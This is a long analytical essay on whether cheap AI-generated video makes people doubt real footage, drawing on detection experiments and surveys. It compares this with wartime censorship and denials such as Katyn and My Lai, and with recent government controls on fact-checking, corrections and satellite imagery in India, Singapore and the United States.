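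Viewers do seem to be biased towards calling nature scenes AI. They recognised only 48% of the real nature clips as real, compared with roughly 72% of the real film and historical clips. They also called most of the nature clips that software had animated or extended AI. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that AI landscapes often look pristine, and a viewer who has noticed this may distrust professional footage of a real lake. When asked how they spotted AI, one participant in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) answered, "Everything looks too perfect". However, the nature result rests on only about six real clips, so a couple of unusual ones could have produced much of it.

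A phone video of an officer hitting a protester is unlikely to look too perfect, but poor quality can also make viewers doubt a recording. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary educational video about viruses and laid a faint moving copy of the picture over it. Viewers found the distorted version less credible, although the presenter said the same things in both.

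### Other experiments with video

The largest of these experiments, by Xue and colleagues, used clips from newer generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2. Average d′ was 0.66 and average c was +0.02, so participants overall did not lean towards calling clips real or AI. But individuals varied considerably. A person one standard deviation more suspicious than average would call about half of the real clips AI, while a person one standard deviation more trusting would call about a fifth of them AI. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each person judged only 18 clips.

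Shi and colleagues tested 40 people on five-second clips of scenes such as a match going into a glass of water. Participants were slightly better at recognising real clips than AI ones according to the paper's text, but slightly worse according to a figure caption. Either way, they mistook real clips for AI about as often as they mistook AI clips for real.

Liang and colleagues tested crisis videos that are closer to the footage officials dispute. Three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real clips, calling them AI 22.8% of the time and saying they were unsure 5.3% of the time. About nine in ten videos in the full set were AI-generated, so these reviewers had more reason than most people to be suspicious.

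In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed people 96 clips with sound from two research collections. Some clips were real, and others had an altered voice, picture or both. In 240 completed assignments, mostly by Americans, participants judged real clips to be fake 22.5% of the time and missed fakes much more often. Ten people judged each clip, and the majority correctly judged 11 of the 12 real clips in each collection. So most of the mistaken doubts were scattered across the real clips rather than concentrated on a few. Online, however, people often read the comments before deciding whether a clip is real, so a few people's doubts could spread to others.

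The last column of the table shows how often each group would have answered "AI" if exactly half of its clips had been fake.

| Study | Real clips recognised | Fakes recognised | "AI" answers in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, 87 people | 64% | 57% | 46% |
| Xue and colleagues, 973 people | 63.5% | 61.5% | 49% |
| Shi and colleagues, 40 people | 69% | 64% | 47% |
| Liang and colleagues, three reviewers per clip | 72% | 60% | 42% |
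| Soprano and colleagues, older collection | 77.5% | 63% | 43% |
| Soprano and colleagues, newer collection | 77.5% | 45% | 34% |

None of these groups leaned toward answering "AI". They rejected between about a fifth and a third of the real clips, mainly because they couldn't tell them from AI-generated ones.

Some experiments can't measure suspicion. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified the AI content when they had to choose between two alternatives on each trial. Someone who suspects everything still has to pick one, so the result shows only that people have some ability to identify AI content.

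People may have been more trusting a few years ago. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. In all three countries, participants judged most of the samples to be human-made, when only half were. Xue and colleagues found a near-zero lean in 2025, but the difference may not mean that suspicion has grown. It could easily come from the material, since the 2022 survey used images, audio and text, not video.

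### Do warnings and lessons help?

A useful lesson would raise d′, while one that only spreads suspicion would lower c. Early results on warnings were discouraging. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that general warnings did not help people spot fakes but made them more likely to call real political videos fake. This is very close to what Chesney and Citron had predicted about public education and the liar's dividend.

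More specific lessons can do better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, using still images. The most effective lesson described common errors, such as merged hands and impossible reflections, with an example of each. People who took it recognised more of the fakes than people who had no lesson (74% compared with 61%), but fewer of the real images (80% compared with 84%).

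That lesson seems to have increased both people's ability to tell real from fake and their suspicion. Based on the group averages, d′ (ability) rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, and c (the lean toward answering "real") fell from about 0.35 to 0.1. People without a lesson leaned toward "real", so the added suspicion made answers more balanced.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. They wanted to rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points. For the best lesson, the plausible range ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

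Even a small rise in the share of real pictures people reject matters if most pictures are real. Suppose someone sees 1,000 pictures, 50 of them AI-generated. At the rates in the experiment, the lesson would help her catch about 6 more fakes but lead her to reject about 38 more real pictures. The lesson would be more worthwhile if she saw more fakes, or if believing a fake did much more harm than doubting a real picture.

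The advice can also become outdated or lead people to the wrong conclusion. The lesson listed incomprehensible text as a sign of a fake, the same clue that misled the people who accused Saeed Ismail over his blanket.

Another lesson explained how AI learns to make pictures. People who read it recognised 84% of the real images, the same as those who had no lesson, and were not clearly better at spotting fakes. This is some evidence against the idea that all education about fakes helps liars, but it isn't strong, because everyone in the experiment already knew that some images would be fake. After two weeks, none of the lessons had a statistically clear effect on spotting fakes, so any harm they do may fade too.

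Watching AI videos may make people doubt real ones, even when nobody is deceived. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, divided 100 people into a group that watched videos clearly disclosed as AI and a group that watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had started with AI reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgments. This is the most direct evidence that AI videos cast doubt on unrelated real footage. But none of the later videos were AI-made, so we can't tell whether the participants had become more suspicious of everything or also better at noticing AI.

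### Looking for fakes is unusual

People in these detection tests knew that some clips might be fake, and they were asked to look for fakes. Shi and colleagues used eye-tracking to see what difference this makes. Their participants watched one set of clips to describe what happened, then another set to spot AI. In an AI clip of a bursting balloon, the stick that popped it turned into two sticks. People describing the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for fakes paid more attention to the stick.

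Across the AI clips, people's eyes also moved further and rested for less time on each spot when they were looking for fakes. They always did this task after the ordinary viewing, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. But people scrolling through a feed quite plausibly watch the balloon and never ask whether the video is real, in which case experiments overstate how much people doubt videos in everyday life.

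How often it is sensible to call a clip AI also depends on the proportion of clips that are fake. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants were about 1.7 times as likely to say "AI" when a clip was AI as when it was real. This likelihood ratio is very weak. If one clip in twenty in a viewer's feed is AI-generated, thinking that a clip looks like AI should raise her estimate of the probability that it is AI only from 5% to about 8%. So a person who sensibly says "AI" to a third of the real clips in a laboratory, where half of all clips are fake, could sensibly say it to almost none at home.

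Lab studies can also understate doubt. Most of these participants judged clips that had no caption and no bearing on anyone they supported, and they couldn't see other viewers calling a clip fake. The experiments with American partisans suggest that people are much more willing to doubt real footage when it embarrasses their own side. A neutral average for videos of cooking and wildlife is therefore weak evidence of how people will treat a video of police violence.

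### What people say about their own trust

Surveys sound more alarming than the experiments. Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* describes a YouGov survey in which Americans who were unsure about something online were six times likelier to assume it was fake than real. That figure covers only cases in which people were unsure, so they could still believe most videos. The reviewers of crisis footage were unsure about only one real clip in nineteen, although they had been asked to look for fakes.

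Survey results on confidence depend heavily on the wording. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that few Americans feel confident they can tell AI content from human content. But Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reports that 71% have at least some confidence about videos. That share falls to 45% without the 26% who were only "somewhat confident". Neither survey tested whether people were right.

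Uncertainty about video could damage trust in news more widely. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), an early British experiment, found that a political deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to fool them, and that the uncertain people trusted news on social media less. Trust in news has since fallen to 37% across 48 countries and territories, having dropped in 29 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. But people have many reasons to distrust the news, and the survey doesn't isolate the effect of video.

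Trust in video itself is harder to track. АПН's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* (2026) reports a poll by the state-linked Russian pollster VCIOM. According to the headline, 46% of Russians have stopped believing online video, but according to the article, they no longer believe what they see on the internet, which is broader. The article also gives no earlier figure, so "no longer" depends on people's memory of how much they used to trust what they saw. No long-running survey seems to ask the same question about video every year. Surveys of trust in news are a poor substitute, since someone can stop trusting a broadcaster and still believe a neighbour's phone video.

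## What did wartime censorship do to the public's ability to check official claims?

Long before AI, people in wartime had to judge official claims with few pictures, because governments decided what newspapers could print and where reporters could go. This censorship hid evidence, whereas dismissing real footage as AI casts doubt on evidence that people have already seen. Governments also disputed public evidence before AI existed, as when the Soviet Union denied committing a massacre at Katyn, in western Russia, for 47 years after the graves became public.

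### Asking editors to censor themselves

Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States put Byron Price, a journalist, in charge of censorship. According to Phi Delta Theta's *Byron Price*, he had been executive news editor of the Associated Press, and his new job let him censor international communications. He had no such power over domestic newspapers and radio stations, so his Office of Censorship wrote codes of practice and asked them to comply. "All we can do is request," he said, in a press report that *America at war! (1941–)* reproduces. He also worried that people would use the voluntary code as an excuse to get embarrassing stories dropped.

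The codes were mainly meant to keep useful information from the enemy. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) asked stations not to air telephone calls, which nobody could vet, or quiz shows in which an enemy agent might reach the microphone. But it also asked them to avoid dramas about the horrors of war, even though these would not have given the enemy any useful information.

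There was a good case for keeping some facts secret. In June 1942 the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known in advance about Japan's plans for the battle of Midway. The navy knew because it had broken Japanese codes. A Japanese officer who read the story might have guessed this and had the codes changed. American sailors could have died as a result, while readers would have lost little by waiting until after the war to learn the truth.

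The ban on photographs of American dead is harder to defend in this way, since the Japanese knew they were killing Americans. Library of America's *George Strock and Life magazine, “Three Americans”* attributes the ban to the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency. Officials called the cabinet that held the rejected pictures "The Chamber of Horrors".

The banned photographs included Strock's picture of three dead soldiers on Buna Beach in New Guinea. Columbia Journalism Review reports that censors feared it would break morale, and that Life could not print it until September 1943, after President Franklin Roosevelt agreed. By then Roosevelt thought the public had become complacent, and McDonald describes the release as part of a campaign to shock people. TIME's *Behind the Picture* calls it the first picture of American dead to appear in an American publication during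 the war, but McDonald says there were earlier ones.

Newspapers reported casualties, so readers knew Americans were dying, but the ban kept them from seeing what those deaths looked like until the government wanted them to. Even then, they had no way to tell how typical the picture was.

### Keeping reporters away from the war

In the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Pentagon controlled what reporters could see. According to American Foreign Relations' *Television The Persian Gulf War*, journalists had to join pools, small groups that shared their reports with everyone else. They also had to travel with military escorts and submit their work for security review. By one count in the Los Angeles Times (1991), only 99 journalists were with the combat forces that January.

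The reviewers didn't have to delete much. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pete Williams, later said that only five disputes over more than 1,300 written pool reports had reached Washington. This may show that the review was reasonable, but it doesn't count the stories that reporters missed because an escort took them somewhere else.

Officials meanwhile showed the public genuine video of guided bombs hitting their targets. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs were guided, and EBSCO notes that the large number of conventional bombs contradicted the claims of "precision bombing". Even viewers who authenticated every clip could have had a false idea of the air war, because the Pentagon chose which clips they saw.

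Iraq let some foreign television crews work in Baghdad, where they filmed the bodies of civilians killed by American bombs in the Amiriyah shelter. But Iraqi officials restricted those crews too, so viewers who wanted to check the American government's account had to rely on footage that Iraq had allowed.

The Pentagon argued that reports of troop numbers, operations or downed aircraft could endanger lives, and some surely could. FAIR, a media watchdog group, objected that the Pentagon also banned coverage of coffins arriving at Dover Air Force Base, and dropped a 48-hour news blackout as soon as the news was good. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, later gave another reason for the restrictions, saying he managed relations with the media "so the press didn't screw us", according to American Journalism Review.

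Nine news organisations sued over the restrictions on Gulf War coverage. Annenberg Classroom's *Media Coverage Limited In Gulf War* records that the war ended before the court decided the case, which made the question moot.

### The photographs from My Lai

Reporters had moved around far more freely in Vietnam, but they still missed the massacre at My Lai for 20 months. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers there, and the army announced that it had killed 128 enemy fighters. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, reported the killing of civilians the same day, but the brigade commander's inquiry concluded that about 20 had died by accident.

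Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer, had been with the soldiers. He handed in the black-and-white film from his army camera but kept the colour film from his own, which showed the bodies of women and small children lying together on a path. The Cleveland Plain Dealer published his pictures in November 1969. They were very hard to reconcile with stray artillery fire or a battle with 128 guerrillas.

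Witnesses exposed the My Lai massacre before the photographs did, though the photographs often get the credit. In March 1969, Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, sent Congress and the Pentagon accounts he had collected from men who were there. The army charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder that September, and the reporter Seymour Hersh broke the story a week before the pictures appeared. The photographs mainly made it harder for the public to dismiss what the witnesses said.

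Even so, in a Minneapolis Tribune poll that December, about half of those asked thought the reports of mass killing were false. They could reject the reports without believing that anyone had the technology to fake Haeberle's pictures.

### How the Soviet Union denied Katyn

Katyn was a harder test because investigators had the bodies. In spring 1940 the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers, and buried more than 4,000 of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. German troops took the area in 1941, and in April 1943 Germany announced that it had found the graves. The Soviet government blamed the Germans for the killings.

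The Germans took captured American officers to see the graves. The Moscow Times' *Secret Memos Show U.S. Hushed Up Katyn Crime* (2012) reports that two of them, John Van Vliet and Donald Stewart, hated the Nazis and didn't want to believe them. The good condition of the dead men's boots and clothes did most to change their minds. If the Germans had killed the Poles after invading in the summer of 1941, the boots would have had at least another year's wear. None of the letters, diaries and newspapers they saw from the graves was dated later than the spring of 1940.

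A sceptic could suspect the Germans of removing any later papers. But there was also evidence that did not come from the Germans. Owen O'Malley, Britain's ambassador to the Polish government in exile, described it in a secret despatch of May 1943, which Katyn Files reproduces. The prisoners' families had received letters until the spring of 1940, after which only a few hundred men, who had been sent to another camp, still wrote. If the others were alive, it was hard to explain why thousands of them had all stopped writing home more than a year before the Germans arrived.

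O'Malley also noticed that the Soviet story kept changing. Officials had told the Poles that the officers had been released, or that there was no information about them. After the German announcement, Moscow first suggested that the bodies were skeletons from an archaeological dig. Then it said that the Germans had captured and murdered the officers in July 1941. When it became clear that some bodies were well preserved, the Soviets said the Germans had put the officers to work and killed them only shortly before announcing the discovery.

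He even suggested a decisive test: a botanist could determine whether the young pines over the graves had been planted in May 1940 or after July 1941. But the Red Army retook Smolensk that autumn, so Moscow again decided who could examine the site.

*The Katyn Controversy* (Fischer, 1999), a history published by the CIA, describes how the NKVD then destroyed a cemetery that the Polish Red Cross had built and removed other evidence. A Soviet commission led by the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko blamed the Germans. In January 1944 it invited foreign journalists to Katyn, along with Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter. They looked at planted evidence and endorsed the commission's findings, though Harriman later withdrew her endorsement. The visit gave them false confidence because the people they were supposed to be checking had arranged what they saw.

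### Allied help with the denial

Britain and the United States could have told the public what their own people had learned. Van Vliet and Stewart sent coded messages from their prison camps supporting the German account. When Van Vliet was freed in 1945, he dictated a full report to army intelligence, whose chief, Clayton Bissell, marked it "Top secret" and ordered him to keep quiet. The only copy disappeared. The US House Select Committee's *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952) concluded that somebody in army intelligence had removed or destroyed it.

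The committee also found out how officials had limited what Polish-language radio said about Katyn. In May 1943, staff from the Office of War Information and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed radio stations, met two members of a broadcasters' committee in New York. The officials wanted a Polish commentator in Detroit to stick to news agency reports on Katyn, and the station's owner complied. The FCC employee was also in New York to discuss renewing the licence of one of the broadcasters. Byron Price's office could only make requests, but a broadcaster would probably find a request harder to refuse while the FCC was considering a licence renewal.

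Winston Churchill promised Stalin "proper discipline in the Polish press". O'Malley wrote that Britain had used its good name to cover up a massacre, as the murderers had used the little conifers.

O'Malley nevertheless thought that few people would call any other course wise or right, and his view is the strongest support for the policy because he believed the Soviets were guilty. The Red Army was doing most of the fighting against Germany. Averell Harriman, the wartime ambassador to Moscow, and Sumner Welles, a former under secretary of state, told the House committee that the Allies had feared the Soviets would make a separate peace with Hitler. A separate peace could have prolonged the war and cost far more lives than the NKVD took at Katyn, and exposing the truth would not have saved any of the victims.

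This is a strong argument for saying nothing in 1943, but the Allies did more than stay silent. A State Department memorandum from that April advised against taking any definite stand on Katyn. Less than two weeks later, Elmer Davis, head of the Office of War Information, gave a broadcast accusing the Nazis of using the massacre as propaganda. The committee said his broadcast accepted the Soviet version.

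The argument also doesn't explain why the American government stayed so cautious for decades after Germany's defeat. Secrecy around Midway protected a source the navy was still using, whereas by the 1950s secrecy about Katyn mostly protected reputations and diplomatic relations.

### What ended the Soviet denial

In 1952 the House committee declared the Soviets guilty of the Katyn massacre, and Western historians published the evidence. From then on, Americans could check the Soviet claim fairly well. Poles couldn't do so openly, because censors suppressed references to the massacre and people risked reprisals for mentioning it. Nobody outside the Soviet government could see its archives.

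Political pressure, rather than a decisive discovery by outsiders, ended the denial. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open discussion of Soviet history, and under him Polish historians asked for the records and demonstrators in Warsaw demanded an inquiry. Early in 1989, three senior officials warned Gorbachev that "time is not our ally". Denying the massacre was becoming more damaging than admitting it, partly because the denial was hurting the Polish government, which was friendly to Moscow.

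UPI (1990) reported that on 13 April 1990 the Soviet news agency Tass blamed the killings on Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, "and his henchmen". Blaming Beria was safe because Stalin's successors had executed him decades earlier. The admission left out the execution order that Stalin himself had signed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and Gorbachev's rival, gave Poland a copy of the order in 1992.

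American archives meanwhile held good evidence: photographs of the forest taken by German aircraft between 1941 and 1944. In 1981, the CIA analyst Robert Poirier found that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived but not while they were there. Later pictures showed the NKVD bulldozing graves. The public learned of these photographs only in 1991, a year after the confession.

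The American government was still making excuses in August 1992, when a State Department official wrote to a victim's son that, at the time of the congressional hearings, the United States had lacked facts that could "clearly refute" the Soviet story. The committee that held those hearings had concluded that Soviet guilt was beyond doubt.

The denial has since come back in a weaker form. *Russia installs exhibition on Polish Russophobia outside Katyn cemetery* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that a Russian state-backed society claims that "a German trace is evident" in the massacre. Russia's parliament confirmed in 2010 that Stalin and other Soviet leaders had ordered the killings (Lezon, *Moscow sparks outrage with 'Polish Russophobia' show at Katyn massacre site*, 2026). Moscow can no longer withdraw the documents, since Poland has copies.

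### Did old lies make people doubt the Holocaust?

Many people distrusted the German account of Katyn because the Nazis lied so often. Allied governments had also damaged their credibility with propaganda during the First World War. The best-known false story was that Germany ran a "corpse factory" that turned dead soldiers into fat and soap. After the war, the public learned that this and other atrocity stories were false or exaggerated. Many historians think the memory of those stories made people slower to believe reports of the Holocaust.

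There is good evidence that people made the comparison at the time. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse factory story, and advised against publicly endorsing them. A year later, when journalists described the Majdanek death camp, The Christian Century, an American Protestant magazine, called the parallel with that story "too striking to be overlooked". Joachim Neander's *Corpse Factory* cites both. The Jewish Press (2022) summarises the historian Walter Laqueur's finding that such memories made people in Britain and the United States, and even Jews, reluctant to believe the news.

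It is much less clear how many people would have believed the reports if the earlier lies had never been told. Antisemitism gave some people another reason to ignore them, and the crime was so large that it would have been hard to believe whoever reported it. In January 1943, a month after the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination, Gallup asked Americans about reports that two million Jews had been killed. Of those asked, 47% thought the reports were true, 29% called them a rumour and the rest had no opinion. But the poll can't distinguish people who doubted because they remembered the corpse factory story from those who doubted for other reasons. The old propaganda clearly gave people a reason to doubt, though some may have used it mainly as an excuse.

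Debunking the false stories also discredited some true ones. German troops really did kill about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, according to the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer, but many people between the wars took those killings for propaganda. Some early reports of the Holocaust repeated a false rumour that the Germans were making soap from Jewish bodies on an industrial scale, which reminded sceptics of the earlier false stories. The fake picture of the Minab funeral similarly cast doubt on the real photograph of the graves.

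The Saturday Evening Post's *Answering the Holocaust Deniers* (2020) reports that in 1944 some of the magazine's readers called a report from a Nazi death camp propaganda. General Dwight Eisenhower responded to such doubts in 1945 by asking leading American editors to see the camps for themselves, and the magazine's editor walked through Dachau four days after the guards had fled. The visitors to Katyn in 1944 had also gone to see for themselves, but they were hosted by the side that had carried out the killings. Eisenhower's army had no crime of its own to hide at Dachau, and survivors were there to tell visitors what had happened.

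### Hiding evidence and discrediting it

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies censorship in China, distinguishes three methods of censorship in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or look for information. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to get, and flooding surrounds it with distracting or confusing material. A summary of her later book, *Censored*, compares censorship to a tax, because a government can keep most people from information just by making it a nuisance to find.

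Postwar Poland used fear to keep people quiet about the Katyn massacre. The Gulf War press pools relied mostly on friction, which makes information harder to get, but the military also created some fear by detaining some journalists. The Soviets may have tried flooding, which distracts people with competing information, in 1969, when they chose Khatyn as the site of a national war memorial. It was one of 9,200 Belorussian villages that the Germans had destroyed, and many people suspect the Soviets chose it because its name sounds like Katyn.

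Dismissing real footage as AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It is most like flooding, because the real recording stays available, but it makes the recording less convincing to people who have already found it rather than harder to find. A government that posts dozens of fake clips of a riot can do both at once.

Hiding evidence takes power, and a single leak can expose what was hidden. The army could not keep My Lai quiet once Ridenhour had talked to the soldiers, and it didn't have Haeberle's colour film. Discrediting evidence still works after a leak, and anyone can try it. Strangers decided that Saeed Ismail was an AI creation without having any control over what he posted.

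Hidden evidence also tends to keep its value. Stalin's execution order was as damning in 1992 as it would have been in 1943. A video that everyone has dismissed as fake may lose its value, because the person who filmed it has less reason to keep the original file, and witnesses who might have supported it may never learn they are needed.

AI dismissals are most like the Katyn denial in that both can work by raising only a little doubt. Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to keep Moscow as an ally, so slight doubt about Soviet guilt was enough to justify doing nothing, even if they weren't convinced that the Germans were guilty. A voter who likes a politician can similarly use slight doubt to justify ignoring an embarrassing video.

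The comparison is weaker on how long a denial can last. The Soviet Union kept its denial going for 47 years with secret archives, a closed site and police who could punish anyone who contradicted it. A minister who dismisses a street video as AI usually has none of these, and if other people were filming, his claim may be disproved within days.

AI can generate a picture of a mass grave, but it can't put physical evidence such as boots and letters in the ground for a pathologist to examine. That evidence helps only people who can get to the grave or who trust someone who has. In 1943 most people could do neither, and had to choose between the German and Soviet accounts.

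## Does doubt about recordings give governments and platforms more authority?

Cheap fakes could leave today's viewers, too, choosing which authority to believe, even when the footage is on their phones. Chesney and Citron expected authorities to gain from this, and the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Recordings let people without standing contradict officials.
2. Cheap fakes mean that a recording no longer proves much by itself.
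3. Viewers who can't judge a recording rely on somebody to authenticate it.
4. Governments, platforms and AI companies are in the best position to do that.
5. So those institutions gain epistemic authority over what happened.

Doubt about recordings doesn't necessarily give governments and platforms more authority, because people may not believe what these institutions tell them. A ministry may be able to declare a video fake, and even make a website publish the declaration, and still fail to convince people.

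### Do doubtful viewers turn to anyone?

Recordings have let outsiders contradict officials, as the pictures from Catalonia showed. A single clip from an unknown account now proves much less than it did, but this matters less when several strangers film the same event. In the protester's case, a hospital record and footage from a shop's camera could restore most of the credibility her video had lost, without a ministry or technology company having to vouch for them.

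It is less clear that doubtful viewers look for someone to authenticate a recording. They may side with their party without anyone telling them to, as Americans often did in the experiments by Barari and colleagues. Others won't care and will keep scrolling. Neither response gives governments or platforms more authority.

### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's IT ministry changed the rules for social media companies so that a unit set up by the central government would identify "fake, false or misleading" posts about the government's own business. A platform would have to remove a flagged post or add a disclaimer (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*). Otherwise it would lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

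This gave platforms a strong reason to obey even when the unit was wrong, because leaving a true video up could expose them to lawsuits, while deleting it would annoy one user. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that two Bombay High Court judges disagreed about the rule in January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel thought it unconstitutional, partly because the government could become "the final arbiter" of claims about itself. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge premature because it rested largely on fears of misuse.

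Gokhale was right that nobody had yet misused the unit. But if a video showed government police hitting a protester, the unit would be working for one side of the dispute, even if its staff were honest. A third judge sided with Patel that September, and the court struck down the rule. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the judgment. Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026) reports that the Association of Indian Magazines, one of the challengers, welcomed the refusal because it stops the government from operating the unit while the case continues.

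The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) still has a fact-check unit without these powers. In April 2026 a video circulated in which an army air defence officer seemed to allege losses and government negligence during Operation Sindoor, India's 2025 military operation against Pakistan. According to News On AIR's *Government refutes claims of negligence in Operation Sindoor video* (2026), the unit called the video AI-generated, blamed Pakistan-based propaganda accounts, and said the officer had made no such remarks. NDTV (2026) reported a similar verdict in July on a video in which a minister seemed to threaten protesting students.

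Both verdicts may well be correct. But the unit would be under pressure to issue the first one even if the officer had said those words, so outsiders should give it little weight without independent analysis. The unit had received 79,259 queries about the government by the end of July (PIB, 2026). That shows a demand for official answers, though people who ask the government whether a video is fake may not believe the reply.

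The government still had power over platforms after losing the court case. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court observed that the government could direct platforms to deal with fake posts about a visit to London by India's chief justice, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Says Centre Can Issue Directions To Intermediaries* (2026). Officials also send takedown notices under another section of India's information technology law. Singh (2026), in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, reports that Meta restricted over 41,000 pieces of content in India in the second half of 2025, nearly triple the number a year earlier. That total covers much more than recordings of public events.

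A government that can get a recording deleted doesn't need people to doubt that the recording is real. One of the notices Singh describes concerned a journalist's video of Hindu pilgrims blocking a highway. The police claimed that the video promoted violence, and apparently did not claim that it was fake.

### Correction orders in Singapore

Singapore's 2019 Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) works mainly by adding the government's version to a post. A correction direction orders whoever posted a false statement of fact to attach a notice that calls it false or links to the government's account. The original can stay up. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 such directions in 92 cases. It also lists 39 directions that made platforms show corrections to users who had seen a falsehood, but none that made a platform disable access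 to one.

The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, had received 24 of these directions by late March 2026. Singapore's digital ministry noted that courts had heard challenges to three of them and upheld the directions each time (MDDI, 2026). That month the government also ordered the site to publish a correction in The Straits Times, the country's main English-language newspaper.

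Days later the site received another direction, over an article analysing parliamentary answers. It complied, but added in The Online Citizen's *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), "Compliance does not constitute agreement." The activist Kokila Annamalai went further and posted an article entitled "I Defy" instead of the notice. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes her trial in October as the first of its kind.

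The government can therefore make critics publish its version of events and prosecute those who refuse. Readers can still believe the critics, and the number of directions issued doesn't indicate how many do. Some may trust a site more because ministers keep correcting it.

Doubt about video could now make these powers more effective against recordings, because readers who see an official notice on a real video already know that such videos can be faked. But that doubt did not create the powers. Singapore passed its law years before anyone could buy a convincing fake clip for a dollar, and the dispute over parliamentary answers involved no recording.

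### Satellite images and internet shutdowns

Governments can more directly influence what people can verify by limiting access to independent evidence. Planet Labs, a Californian company, sells satellite images to news organisations and other customers. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that during the Iran war, Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April, the company told customers that it would withhold images taken since 9 March and expected to do so until the war ended.

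Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same. In an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Planet described the request as voluntary. Byron Price also relied on requests during the Second World War, but American satellite companies need a government licence to operate, which makes such a request harder to refuse.

TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) calls satellite images one of the few tools news organisations had for verifying strikes. The graves at Minab dated from about a week before the cut-off. If the school had been hit two weeks later, outsiders would probably have found it much harder to check the photograph that spring.

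In early July Planet restored its images of almost 800 places in Iran. Outsiders could then see damage including cratered runways, wrecked aircraft and sunken ships, according to InternetUA, which relayed a BBC report. Verified videos had already shown that many sites were hit, but the images showed more clearly which buildings were targets and how badly they were damaged.

Restrictions soon returned. Later that month, after an American request, the European Union agreed to delay images of the Gulf from its Copernicus satellites by 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of new pressure on commercial companies. By 2 December, NEWSru.co.il was reporting that companies were again limiting their images of the region.

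American officials justify withholding the images by saying that Iran could use them to aim at American bases. This is a good reason to withhold recent images of bases in the Gulf, since a picture of where one missile landed helps in aiming the next. The reason is much weaker for bombed sites in Iran, because Iranian officials can go to an airbase and inspect the craters themselves, so withholding those images mostly hurts journalists and the public.

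An internet shutdown stops witnesses from posting evidence. Iran's government cut off the country's internet during the protests in January 2026. In India, where more protests were due on 10 October, authorities extended an order against the messaging app Bitchat for three more days, according to people aware of the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Bitchat uses Bluetooth to pass messages between nearby phones without an internet connection.

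A shutdown can also make a recording that survives it less credible. A forger would have had very little time to make a clip match what other people filmed if a witness posted it within minutes, but would have had three weeks if the shutdown delayed the post that long. Officials can then ask why the video took so long to appear, even though they caused the delay.

Governments restricted reporters in 1991, when nobody thought the footage was synthetic, so none of this depends on generative AI. But such restrictions do more damage once people doubt recordings, because a doubted clip needs support from other evidence. A satellite image that only confirmed a trusted video in 2015 may now be what persuades people that the video is real.

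### Checks that only the company can run

AI companies have evidence about fakes that nobody else has. Google's SynthID watermark exposed the fake Eiffel Tower picture, and OpenAI's verification tool helped expose the fake picture of the couple in their underwear. Outsiders can use tools like these, but they generally can't inspect how a detector produced its result or build their own, so they have to trust the company.

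Such tools give companies only narrow authority, however. A company can recognise what its own generator made, but it can't confirm that a protester's video is real, because a clip without its watermark might come from another generator. A company may also be reluctant to publicise that its product made a fake that started a riot.

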